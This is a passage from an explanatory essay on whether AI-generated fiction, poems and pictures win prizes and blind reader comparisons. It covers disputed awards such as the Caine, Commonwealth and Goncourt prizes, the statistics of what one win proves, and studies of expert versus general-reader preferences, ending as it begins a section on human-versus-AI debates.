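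DeMicoli raised a more specific objection, telling WhosWho.mt (2026) that the accusers had tested the published version of his story, not the manuscript that the judges read. He said that editors had corrected, restructured and partly rewritten it in between, and that the detector had flagged some of the material they revised or added. He also said that some passages came, in places word for word, from pieces he had published as far back as 2010. Running the detector on his submitted manuscript and the older pieces would test both claims. The Foundation used no AI tools in its review, citing consent and ownership of unpublished work. That reason applies to manuscripts and drafts but is weaker for stories that Granta had already put online.

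### The Caine Prize and the Prix Goncourt

The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar accusation in October 2026. The Atlantic published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara about the winning story, "The Blue Fighter", by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. The story is about a father who ruins his family's finances by buying exotic fish. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram had labelled the whole story as AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza said the work was entirely his own and drew on his family's life.

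The Caine Prize's trustees published more about their review than the Commonwealth Foundation had. They said in a statement on the prize's *Press* page that an independent digital forensics investigator had analysed the metadata of the author's drafts. The investigator identified four Word documents with up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Other records showed the story's development from an idea in April 2025 to a finished text that June. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the award stands.

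Editing time is hard to reconcile with someone pasting in a finished story from a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about smaller contributions, because a document's metadata records when someone worked on it but not where each sentence came from. The Atlantic did not withdraw its claim. It told NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as entirely human, and that it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that the analysis was right. The argument from previous winners is the same as the one based on the older Commonwealth winners, but it rests on fewer stories.

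The Académie Goncourt, which judges France's most prestigious literary award, the Prix Goncourt, made the opposite decision. In September 2026 it removed *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien, from the prize's first list of 16. *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (Murua, 2026) quotes the Académie's statement, which cited past plagiarism by Orélien and the agreement of several analyses that the book was "in all likelihood largely the product of Artificial Intelligence". Orélien had denied using AI and said he and his publishers were gathering evidence to prove he hadn't. He later declined to comment on either accusation. One member of the Académie, Pascal Bruckner, publicly opposed the removal.

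RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) reports that the Académie's president, Philippe Claudel, defended the decision on French radio by saying that the results agreed whichever detector was used. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the detectors were trained on similar examples, because they may then make the same mistakes. If the Académie is right, a panel of prominent writers longlisted a mostly AI-generated novel without noticing. But the novel did not win, and the judging was not blind, because the members knew its publisher and credited author.

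Accusations also depend on which books people choose to check. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that racism lay behind the scrutiny of Black writers. Testing a whole list avoids singling anyone out, though it does not remove any bias in the detector. Pangram tested all the Commonwealth winners, and RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reports that all eight novels on the Goncourt's second list went through Pangram's detector.

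The three organisers treated detector results differently. The Commonwealth Foundation declined to use detectors, the Caine trustees held that detectors alone can't reliably settle authorship, and the Académie Goncourt relied heavily on analyses of the text as well as the plagiarism. A count of AI successes based on organisers' rulings would therefore partly reflect their policies. In 2027 the Caine Prize will require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers, and will give its judges guidance on raising concerns. Similar assurances from shortlisted writers did not prevent the dispute over the Commonwealth prize.

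### Jiangsu and the Akutagawa Prize

AI wrote most of *The Land of Machine Memories*, which won second prize at a science-fiction competition in China's Jiangsu province in 2023. Shen Yang, a journalism professor at Tsinghua University, used 66 prompts over about three hours to generate a draft of more than 40,000 characters, and entered an excerpt of nearly 6,000. One of the judges, Fu Changyi, had encouraged him to enter. Fu told a Chinese newspaper that he did not tell the other judges how the text had been made, because he wanted to see their judgement (Language Log, *AI wins literary prize?*, 2023).

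This arrangement resembles a small experiment because Fu knew the origin of the text while the other judges did not know that AI was involved. But Fu had an interest in the outcome, and his own opinion could not be blind.

The prize was also less exclusive than the headlines suggested. Nearly 200 works competed, and the organisers gave out six grand prizes, 14 first prizes, 18 second prizes and 27 third prizes. About one entry in five did at least as well as Shen's, and about one in three won something. The result shows that his text could compete with the better entries in this contest, though the judges placed 20 works above it.

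Shen also contributed considerably. When he asked for a rewrite in the style of Kafka, the model compared the heroine to a character in Kafka's works, and he had to tell it to leave out the name. He kept correcting it in this way and entered only about a seventh of the draft. Like Jason Allen in Colorado, he entered work that he and an AI had produced together, and nobody tested what the model would have produced from a single request.

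Rie Kudan used AI much more sparingly in *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*, which won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's leading literary awards, in January 2024. After winning, she estimated that about 5% of the book quoted ChatGPT word for word. The prize goes to work already published under its author's name, so the judges knew whose novel they were reading.

Kudan's win is a confirmed case of a prize-winning book that contains AI text, but it is very weak evidence that AI can write prize-winning fiction. By her own estimate, she wrote about 95% of the words, and she decided where the rest would go. She said in later interviews that she used ChatGPT's sentences for the replies of a chatbot in the story. Those replies had to sound like a machine, so they did not need to pass for a person's writing.

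## What a single reported win can and cannot prove

Suppose everyone agrees that AI wrote a prize-winning story. The win would be remarkable if the story was the only AI entry among thousands. But if AI wrote half the entries and only one of the many winners, AI might have done badly.

### The arithmetic of one win

Let s be the share of entries made by AI, and let r be an AI entry's chance of winning relative to a human entry's. At r = 1 the two are equally likely to win, which is parity. At r = 0.1 an AI entry is a tenth as likely to win. The chance that a given prize goes to AI is

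sr / (sr + 1 − s)

This works like a raffle in which each human entry has one ticket and each AI entry has r tickets. If AI made 100 of 1,000 entries and r = 0.1, the AI entries have 10 tickets in total and the human entries have 900. The chance that an AI entry wins is then 10 in 910, or about 1.1%.

Many contests give several prizes. For example, the Commonwealth Foundation picks five regional winners each year. If each prize goes to AI with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one AI winner among five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The table gives this chance for several values of s and r.

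| Share of entries made by AI (s) | AI entry a tenth as likely to win (r = 0.1) | Equally likely (r = 1) | Ten times as likely (r = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 5% | 41% | 98% |
| 20% | 12% | 67% | 99.8% |
| 40% | 28% | 92% | over 99.9% |

If s is 10%, at least one AI win is about 7.6 times as likely at parity as under a tenfold disadvantage. Someone who thought the two equally plausible beforehand should now give parity a probability of about 88%. But the win is weak evidence that AI is better than the human entrants. Compared with parity, at least one AI win is only 1.5 times as likely if an AI entry has twice a human entry's chance, and 2.4 times as likely if it has ten times the chance. If the other four winners are known to be human, the evidence even favours parity over a tenfold advantage, by about 2.5 to 1.

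These figures assume it is certain that AI made the winning entry. If one in ten contests without an AI winner produces a false accusation that people believe, the 7.6 falls to about 3.2. The prizes may also not be independent. When one panel awards all five, the judges' shared taste for a certain style can produce several AI wins or none, so the five prizes are weaker evidence than five separate contests would be.

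### When nobody knows the share of AI entries

Organisers rarely know s, the share of entries made by AI. The comparison between parity and a tenfold disadvantage holds fairly well without it, since the ratio is 9.7 to 1 if AI made 1% of entries and 3.3 to 1 if it made 40%. Estimating r, how likely an AI entry is to win relative to a human one, is much harder because the result depends heavily on s. If AI takes one prize in ten over many contests, an AI entry is 11 times as likely to win as a human one if AI made 1% of entries, equally likely if it made 10%, and a ninth as likely if it made half.

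Published estimates of s vary widely. Neil Clarke, editor of the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, reported that 38% of its February 2023 submissions led to bans for AI use (quoted in Willison, *a concerning trend*). He added that AI submissions mostly went to magazines that pay well and are always open to submissions. The New England Review, which receives nearly 10,000 submissions a year but opens for only several weeks twice a year, wrote in an undated statement that it had not yet seen a surge. Scholarships360, a scholarship website, ran detection software on the 986 essays in one of its own competitions, and the software flagged 410 (42%) as AI.

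Estimates from neighbouring fields fall between these extremes. The 2026 position-paper track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected 18.4% of its submissions for containing substantial AI text, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). *StoryScope* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. None of these numbers can be used as an estimate for a particular prize, because they depend on who submits and on how much AI text counts as AI use.

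Even a venue that checks for AI entries may reveal nothing about r. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, reports that suspicious stories rose by about 130 a month in 2025 and that none had a chance of reaching the second round. But Clarkesworld doesn't accept AI-assisted work, and Clarke rejects a story on suspicion alone, however good it is, even when he is not certain enough to ban the author.

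### Two venues that counted the losers

The editors of the management journal *Organization Science* choose among competing papers, though not in a contest, and have published what happened to the AI-written ones. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports Pangram scores for the abstracts of 4,715 papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. Pangram scored 473 of them, about 10%, at 70% AI or more. The journal invited revisions of 15 of these papers (3.2%), compared with 11.1% of all other papers, so r, the ratio of the two rates, is about 0.29. Even at this lower rate, five invitations drawn at random would include at least one heavily AI-written paper about one time in seven.

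Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors who made these decisions probably did not recognise the AI writing. But the low r may partly reflect which researchers rely on AI. In a comparison of papers by the same authors, AI use no longer had a statistically significant effect on decisions. Another 46 of the 473 papers had been neither rejected nor invited back, presumably because they were still under review, so r could rise.

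Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award, a prize for science-based short fiction, points the other way. It accepts AI entries, allows one entry per person and withholds entrants' personal details from the judges, according to the rules published by its organiser, the newspaper company Nikkei. Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026) reports 491 partly AI-made works among 2,107 entries, up from 93 among 1,657 the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI. The best-fitting value of r is about 10. If partly AI-made works were exactly as likely to win as other entries, they would take three or more of the four prizes only about 4% of the time.

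This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 491 includes entries to a separate junior division. If AI users made up 40% of the general division, they would win at least three of its four prizes about 18% of the time at parity. The count also combines very different uses of AI. According to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a public list of prizes won by works that used AI or were suspected of it, the top winner's disclosed use was apparently limited to naming a fictional disease. Another winner, Rino Takinouchi, started from ChatGPT's material but fixed its broken logic and changed the ending. So r here compares writers who used AI in any way with those who did not, whereas at *Organization Science* it compares mostly AI-written texts with the rest.

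r also depends on what share of entries win a prize. Suppose AI stories are as good as human ones on average but vary less, with a spread 70% as wide, and that the quality of both follows a bell curve. If a third of entries win something, an AI story has about four-fifths of a human story's chance of winning. If only one in a thousand wins, an AI story has about a two-hundredth of a human story's chance. A system can therefore match the average entrant and still almost never win a major prize.

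### Choosing the best of many outputs

An entrant who generates many stories and submits the best one gives the judges an unrepresentative sample of the system's work. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 independent outputs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the system's mean, a level that about one output in 15 reaches. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one in 160 reaches. The best of 900, roughly the number of pictures Jason Allen chose from in Colorado, is about 3.2 above.

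Choosing the best of several outputs can reverse a comparison between a system and human entrants. Suppose a system's average story is one standard deviation worse than the average human entry, with the same spread. A randomly chosen story from the system would fall below the human average 84% of the time, but the best of ten would, on average, be half a standard deviation above it.

The calculation assumes that the entrant can tell which output the judges will like best. If the entrant's ratings correlate with the judges' at only 0.5, the expected gain halves. The winning entry therefore reflects both the system's best outputs and the entrant's taste.

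In two studies summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink tested how selection affects the way people judge poems from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When the researchers picked the GPT-2 poems themselves, judges preferred the human poems 57% of the time. In the second study, judges preferred human poems more strongly when the GPT-2 poems were chosen at random than when people had selected them, and they identified the random ones more accurately. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) describes the differences as small. It also reports a haiku study in which readers found AI poems made with human intervention more beautiful than human poems or AI poems made without it.

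Real prizes can involve much more human work than this. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2 on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited its poems. According to Yu, the resulting book won a Slovak prize in 2021 for the year's best original poetry collection. Without this extra training, GPT-2 had lost to human poets in a blind test, even with its poems hand-picked. The first AI-assisted story to win a Hoshi prize, in 2022, was one of 101 that a writer had made with AI in three weeks. The writer had written most of the winning story, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated.

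### Which wins become known

The ratio of 7.6 to 1 holds only for a contest chosen before anyone knows the result. News coverage usually starts from the result, because only AI wins are newsworthy. Suppose 100 contests each give five prizes, AI makes 10% of the entries, and each AI entry is a tenth as likely to win as a human one. The chance of at least one AI win somewhere is still 99.6%. If AI entries were as likely to win as human ones, that chance would be practically 100%, so hearing that AI has won somewhere barely helps to distinguish the two cases. Yu's list is similarly limited as a source of success rates, because it leaves out the entries that lost.

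Other wins go uncounted because nobody discovers that AI produced the entry, and these may include some of the best AI entries. In one of the experiments analysed by Chen and colleagues, people rated ten poems without being told that AI had written some of them, then judged whether a person or AI had written each. They judged the poems they had rated highest to be human-written 73% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. If prize judges and readers behave the same way, an excellent AI story is less likely to arouse suspicion than a mediocre one.

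A lack of known AI wins is weak evidence that AI does badly, because some AI winners are never discovered. If AI takes 10% of prizes, a contest with five prizes has about a 41% chance of having at least one AI winner. If only a quarter of AI wins are discovered, the chance of a known AI winner falls to about 12%. Reporting bias makes AI look more successful, while undiscovered wins make it look less so, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

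Entrants also choose where to compete. Someone who wants an AI win can pick a category with few strong rivals, or a competition that gives awards to a large share of its entrants. Some prizes attract AI work by design. Yu lists three AI-related winners of the Robert Coover Award, a prize for electronic literature, where computational methods are part of the art form. In a category where AI made 95% of the entries, AI entries would win about two-thirds of the prizes even if each were a tenth as likely to win as a human entry.

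### When one case is enough

These selection effects don't weaken the claim that an AI-made work can win, because one verified case is enough to prove it. In 2025 a web novel won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award at the AlphaPolis Fantasy Novel Awards in Japan. Yu reports that its author said generative AI had made a large majority of the book. If the author is right, a mostly AI-generated novel can win over a prize's judges and its readers, and later failures by AI entries would not change that.

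A single win is enough evidence for some decisions. It shows an organiser who wants to exclude AI that judging alone will not keep it out. A publisher who wants to commission novels from a model also needs to know how often the model succeeds, how many drafts someone must read and how much editing the best one needs.

### What an organiser would have to record

Five winners give little information about a rate, but organisers could also count the AI entries that reach a longlist. If AI made 10% of entries, parity predicts about 20 AI works on a longlist of 200, and a tenfold disadvantage predicts about two. To measure such a rate, an organiser would have to record:

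- the number of entries in each category, and how many used AI, under a definition that separates small uses from mostly generated work
- the stage that every entry reached, including the losers
- the model and tools behind each AI entry, the number of outputs the entrant generated, and how the entrant chose and edited the one submitted
- how many works each person entered, and their experience
- the results of checking drafts and working files from a random sample of all entries, so that discovery does not depend on suspicion
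- whether the judges knew or suspected that an entry used AI before they decided

The organiser would also have to commit to publishing the figures before knowing whether any AI entry had won.

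## Blind comparisons in which the true authors are known

Few contests keep full records of how entries were made, but a 2024 student contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) came close. Students could enter work made with or without AI, and they explained in a separate file how they had made it. In *Creative Writing and AI*, Park (2026) describes the short-story category, for which she was head judge. She and two other literature scholars read 41 stories without knowing their origins, scored them separately and added up the scores. They learned only afterwards that students had written 16 of the stories alone, left four entirely to AI and worked with AI on the other 21. These figures rest on what the students declared, but the students had little reason to hide permitted AI use.

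A joint story won, and all four machine-only stories ranked in the middle. Four stories are too few to show that AI alone writes adequately but cannot win. If every story had been equally likely to win, there would have been a 90% chance (37 in 41) that none of the four did. The joint win is equally weak evidence that joint writing is better, because slightly more than half the entries were joint.

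The middling ranks of the four machine-only stories are more informative. If "the middle" means the middle half of the field, four stories placed at random would all land there only about 6% of the time. This suggests that the machine-only stories varied little in quality, and a consistently average writer rarely wins a prize. The field was also weak, since most entrants had less than a year's practice in creative writing.

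All three judges felt certain that AI had played a large part in "Being Ashore is a Trap", a story with a sea-creature detective and slightly odd prose. A student had spent 15 to 30 hours writing it without AI. This one confident mistake is not enough to support Park's conclusion that telling human from machine writing is virtually impossible. The judges decided for each entry whether AI had helped (Logan, 2024), and a tally of those decisions would be better evidence.

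The winner, Ruei-Jie Chang, asked Claude what a robot would find interesting about stargazing and built a plot from the answers. She drafted the story in a mixture of Chinese and English, had Claude translate it, and revised the result. Her narrator is a robot, so a machine-like tone suited the story, as it suited the chatbot in Rie Kudan's novel. In her artist's statement for *Stargazers*, Chang also credits ChatGPT and says it is inherently hard to tell where the work originated. The judges' scores can't show this either, because the judges had no version written without AI to compare it with.

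### General readers of poems and stories

In a controlled comparison, the researchers decide how many works of each kind to include and how many people judge them. Porter and Machery (2024) took 50 poems by ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, write 50 more in their styles. They used the first five poems it produced for each poet rather than picking the best. In one experiment, 1,634 people guessed whether poems were written by a human or by AI and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

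In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems, five human and five AI. Some were told that people wrote all ten, some that AI did, and the rest were told nothing about authorship. Across these groups, the AI poems scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of overall quality, and every AI poem scored above every human poem. If authorship made no difference, this would happen once in 252 times, so luck in the choice of poems is an unlikely explanation.

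The reason for the readers' preference is less clear. Nine in ten of them read poetry a few times a year at most, and Porter and Machery think they liked the AI poems because these were more direct and easier to understand. Readers rated the AI poems clearly higher on 13 of 14 qualities, the exception being originality. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. He knew which poems were ChatGPT's, so his opinion was not blind, but it is compatible with the result, because occasional readers can prefer a poem that a more demanding reader finds banal.

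Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found a similar result for fiction in *Bot or not* (Judgment and Decision Making, 2026). Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by people and three by AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers also told readers that a person or an AI had written the story, and this was sometimes false. Readers rated the AI stories higher, and gave the highest ratings to AI stories they believed a person had written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

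The number of stories matters more than the number of readers. With three AI stories and three human ones, the AI stories would take the top three places one time in 20 even if authorship made no difference. More readers would make the averages for these six stories more precise, but wouldn't show whether other stories would give the same result. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave 100 writing prompts to 100 students and to ChatGPT, and had 380 people read from the resulting 200 stories. These readers found the students' and ChatGPT's stories equally novel and entertaining but were less absorbed by ChatGPT's, whereas Sears and Weisberg's readers were more absorbed by the AI stories.

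*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026) also found little difference in a blind comparison of human and AI stories. People rated the stories on 11 aspects of creativity, and the AI stories were reliably ahead on only two, authenticity and elaboration. Language models that rated the same stories, also without knowing the sources, strongly favoured the AI ones, so researchers can't make up for a shortage of human readers by using models as judges.

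### Experts and general readers judging the same prose

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave the same pairs of texts to two groups. The first group was 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the field's main graduate degree. The second was 516 university-educated general readers from Britain and the United States, recruited online.

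The MFA writers also wrote the human texts. Their task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. For each author they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen, based on a real passage by that author. They earned $75 per text and had no time limit. Three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI text.

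Readers chose the better-written text in each pair. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the text that better captured its style. The MFA writers never judged their own work.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the works of 30 living authors, making a separate version for each author. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. They trained each version to turn the descriptions back into its author's passages, leaving out the passages on which the test was based. Each version then wrote one text, which competed with all three human texts for that author.

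| Readers and question | Share choosing the AI text when models had instructions only | Share choosing it after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| MFA readers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The figures in the middle column are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which can make the preferences look larger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds that readers chose the AI text by the odds that they chose the human one. With only two options, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI text. The MFA readers' ratio for the quality of the prompted texts was 0.13, which means they chose the human text about 2.8 times as often as the AI one, not nearly eight times as often.

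The MFA writers and the 131 lay judges read the same texts but disagreed about which side wrote better. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons both groups gave for their choices. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a text was easy to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The lay judges also agreed very little with one another, so their 57% is an average of many different tastes.

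After fine-tuning, the MFA readers also preferred the AI's writing, but only modestly, at 58% (with an uncertainty range of about 52% to 63%). Besides the training, the second stage also differed from the first in using only GPT-4o and 30 of the 50 authors. But the AI's share of the quality votes, with both groups of readers combined, rose for 24 of those 30 authors, so the choice of authors doesn't explain the reversal.

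Fine-tuning also removed many signs of AI writing. Pangram, the detector that several of the accusations against prize-winning authors relied on, flagged 97% of the prompted AI texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The MFA readers tended to like prompted texts less when Pangram scored them higher, but this link was much weaker after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés accounted for only about 16% of the original link. Prize organisers who use a detector can therefore miss the AI entries that expert judges are most likely to favour.

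The fine-tuned models had an advantage in imitating style. Each had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 excerpts and whatever else they had read. Imitation is also an unusual assignment for writers whose training encourages them to develop their own voice. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model could beat these writers at short imitations of known authors, but it did not test whether the model could develop a good voice of its own.

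### Experienced writers as opponents

The MFA writers were at the start of their careers. *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, with a more accomplished writer, the prize-winning Spanish-language novelist Patricio Pron. Pron and the model each proposed 30 titles for imaginary films, then each wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for every one of the 60 titles. GPT-4 wrote one set in Spanish and another in English. Six critics and literature scholars scored the texts from 0 to 3 on several qualities, without knowing who had written each.

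Pron clearly outscored GPT-4 on every quality. He averaged 1.94 for creativity, about double GPT-4's score, and 1.70 for originality of style, against GPT-4's 0.36 in Spanish and 0.63 in English. Experts gave GPT-4 the top mark for creativity 11 times, but no two gave it to the same text. The experiment had only one human writer, so the margin might have been different with another leading novelist.

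The fantasy writer Mark Lawrence ran a less formal test on his blog. *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) reports on eight stories, four by ChatGPT and four by published novelists, including Lawrence and Robin Hobb. The novelists had sold about 15 million books between them. Each story was about 350 words, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Votes per question ranged from 964 for the first story to 474 for the last. ChatGPT's stories had the higher average rating, and one of them was rated highest of the eight. In a similar test two years earlier, the human authors had done better overall.

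Lawrence, who hates the result, points out that the four authors mostly write long series and do not specialise in very short fiction. Their sales as novelists are therefore a poor guide to how strong the human side was in this test. One commenter who reads a lot of very short fiction thought none of the eight stories came close to being a good example of it.

Letting one work represent a famous writer is also risky. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, asked 20 people to compare two stories by ChatGPT-4o with one by Alberto Moravia. These readers judged only one of Moravia's many stories.

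### Who chooses the works

In late 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked 11,000 people to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. Chen and colleagues later used the data to study how liking a picture relates to judging it human-made. In *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, Alexander reports that the median participant got 60% right and professional artists averaged 66%. The two most popular pictures were by AI, as were six of the top ten.

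Six of the ten best-liked pictures were AI-made. Since 26 of the 50 pictures in the test were AI-made, about five would reach the top ten if origin made no difference, and six or more would get there about two times in five. The result also depends on the mix of styles. Most of the best-liked AI pictures were Impressionist, and the test had only one human Impressionist painting, an unpopular Gauguin. When Alexander removed all the Impressionist pictures, human works took the top two places and four of the top ten were AI-made.

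Alexander also selected the pictures on both sides carefully. He asked AI artists for their best work and rejected pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, as well as most of those in DALL·E's familiar style. For the human side, he looked for prestigious works and avoided subjects that AI draws badly, such as tangled wrestling poses. He writes that this makes the test unrepresentative of the AI images people normally see. It measures how well the best AI pictures do without their most common faults. Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, relays the writer Max Read's objection that participants were reacting to image files stripped of all context. Participants therefore couldn't take a painting's size or surface into account.

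In a New York Times quiz from March 2026, Claude picked existing pieces of strong writing and wrote its own version of each, and readers chose between the two without knowing which was which. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this result in support of their own findings. The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, objected that not all the human samples were especially good and that many readers of American poetry would recognise one of them at once.

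This objection matters because the quiz had only five pairs. If 54% is the average across the pairs, an even split on four of them and a 70% vote for the AI text in the fifth would produce it. One weak human passage could therefore account for the AI's whole lead, however many people voted.

The choice of task also affects the result. In *Pron vs Prompt*, GPT-4 wrote better synopses for Pron's titles than for its own. The experts scored them 57% higher for originality of style, and the improvement was statistically significant for four of the six qualities tested. Pron's scores were about the same for both sets of titles. He told the researchers that he had disliked GPT-4's titles and had tried to take them in completely different directions. A few words from a good writer improved the model's work considerably, so it is hard to credit the model alone when a skilled person has written the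 prompt.

Music offers less evidence about preference. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) avoided hand-picking by using songs that ordinary customers had made with Suno, a commercial music generator. Listeners heard an AI song and a human one and had to identify which was which. They did so more reliably when the two songs were similar, and judged mainly by the vocals and technical flaws. But the researchers did not ask which song listeners preferred, and recognising a song as AI-made may not mean disliking it, since the generated pictures that van Hees and colleagues' participants recognised most easily tended to be popular. Joint works also won the music and visual-art categories in the Mellichamp Initiative's *UCSB AI/Human Creativity Contest* (2024), but the music category had only 13 entries.

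### Design choices that can reverse a result

| Comparison | Length | Who wrote the prompts and chose the AI works | Human side | Judges | Whose work did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSB stories, 2024 | Short story | Student entrants | Students, mostly novices | Three literature scholars | A joint story won; machine-only stories came mid-table |
| Poems, 2024 | Short poem | Researchers, who kept the first five outputs per poet | Well-known poets | General readers | AI |
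| Film synopses, 2024 | About 600 words | Researchers, using titles by Pron and GPT-4 | One prize-winning novelist | Six critics and scholars | Human |
| Pictures, 2024 | One image | AI artists made them; Alexander chose among them | Famous painters and digital artists | 11,000 volunteers | AI, slightly |
| Fantasy stories, 2025 | About 350 words | Lawrence, who also competed | Four novelists outside their usual form | Blog readers | AI |
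| Imitations by prompted models, 2025 | Up to 450 words | Researchers, with the same instructions for both sides | MFA writers | MFA readers and general readers | Human for MFA readers; AI for general readers, on quality only |
| Imitations by fine-tuned models, 2025 | Up to 450 words | Researchers, with one output per author | MFA writers | MFA readers and general readers | AI for both groups |
| New York Times quiz, 2026 | Short passage | Journalists ran the quiz; Claude also chose the human passages | Published writers | 86,000 newspaper readers | AI, slightly |

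In these comparisons, general readers usually preferred the AI work, while experts preferred the human work unless the model had been fine-tuned. Most of the comparisons, however, differ from each other in several ways. Pron beat GPT-4 and Lawrence's novelists lost to ChatGPT, but the two tests also used different models, tasks and judges, so we can't tell from them how much the strength of the human writers mattered.

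The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change one thing and hold the others constant. Chakrabarty and colleagues changed only the judges, and the winner changed. Their comparison of prompted and fine-tuned models is nearly as well controlled. Alexander's recount without the Impressionists shows that the mix of works can also change which side wins. The best evidence on the selection of outputs is the pair of studies by Köbis and Mossink, in which GPT-2's poems did somewhat worse when nobody had picked out the good ones. None of these studies compared both novices and prize-winning writers with the same model on the same task, which would isolate the effect of the human writers' skill.

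### Longer works

None of these comparisons used texts close to the length of a novel. Lawrence chose 350 words because he expected AI to do best in very short fiction, and he thinks people would have won easily with novellas. FlowingData (2026) similarly argued that the short, isolated passages in the New York Times quiz do not require sustained coherence. Both predictions are plausible for the models of the time, but they still need to be confirmed by a blind test, which is hard to run because each judge can read only a few long works.

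*Spoiler Alert* (2026) provides indirect evidence by introducing an automatic measure of how predictable a story's ending is as the story goes on. New Yorker stories by professional authors kept their tension as they approached the end, whereas AI stories became predictable well before it. Length and genre did not explain the difference. Readers of longer works might notice this weakness, but the measure does not show whether they do.

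Sales figures cover whole books. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI sold less than the human-written ones. Buyers can see the cover, the author's name and the reviews, so this is far from a blind comparison. Someone who publishes AI novels in bulk may also spend less promoting each one.

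Judges who read a single AI work also can't notice repetition between works. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarises research by Xu and colleagues, who found that the same plot elements recur when a model writes many stories, while human plots rarely repeat one another. This repetition doesn't hurt an entrant who submits one story to a prize, but it would hurt a magazine that published a model's work every month. The experts in *Pron vs Prompt*, who read 60 of GPT-4's synopses, became better at recognising its style as they read more.

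## Debates and persuasion contests against skilled humans

Debates test how well a competitor answers an opponent, a skill that comparisons of finished works, such as story contests, don't measure. Winning a debate is also harder to define, because people score debates in three different ways.

### Verdicts, ratings and opinion change

In the British Parliamentary style, which many university debating tournaments use, judges rank the teams and score each speech. *DebateBench* (2025) collected such scores for 256 speeches from 32 debates. These judges know the conventions of competitive debating, so a speech that impresses them may not impress other people.

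Researchers often ask raters to score separate qualities, such as clarity, evidence or originality. These scores show what a speaker does well, but not how much each quality should count towards winning.

Public debates often measure opinion change. Audience members say before and after the debate whether they are for the motion, against it or undecided, and the side whose support grows most wins. If only the final vote counted, the side the audience already agreed with would usually win. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) studied 108 debates from Intelligence Squared, an American series that scores debates this way. Laughter and applause for each side were related to the result, which suggests that the votes partly reflect what happened on stage. But many results were close, and in 30% of the debates the two sides' changes in support differed by less than 10 percentage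 points.

### Project Debater's defeat in 2019

IBM scored its best-known debate between a human and a machine by measuring how opinions changed. On 11 February 2019 in San Francisco, its Project Debater system argued that governments should subsidise preschool. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world universities championships. Each had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two four-minute speeches and a two-minute summary.

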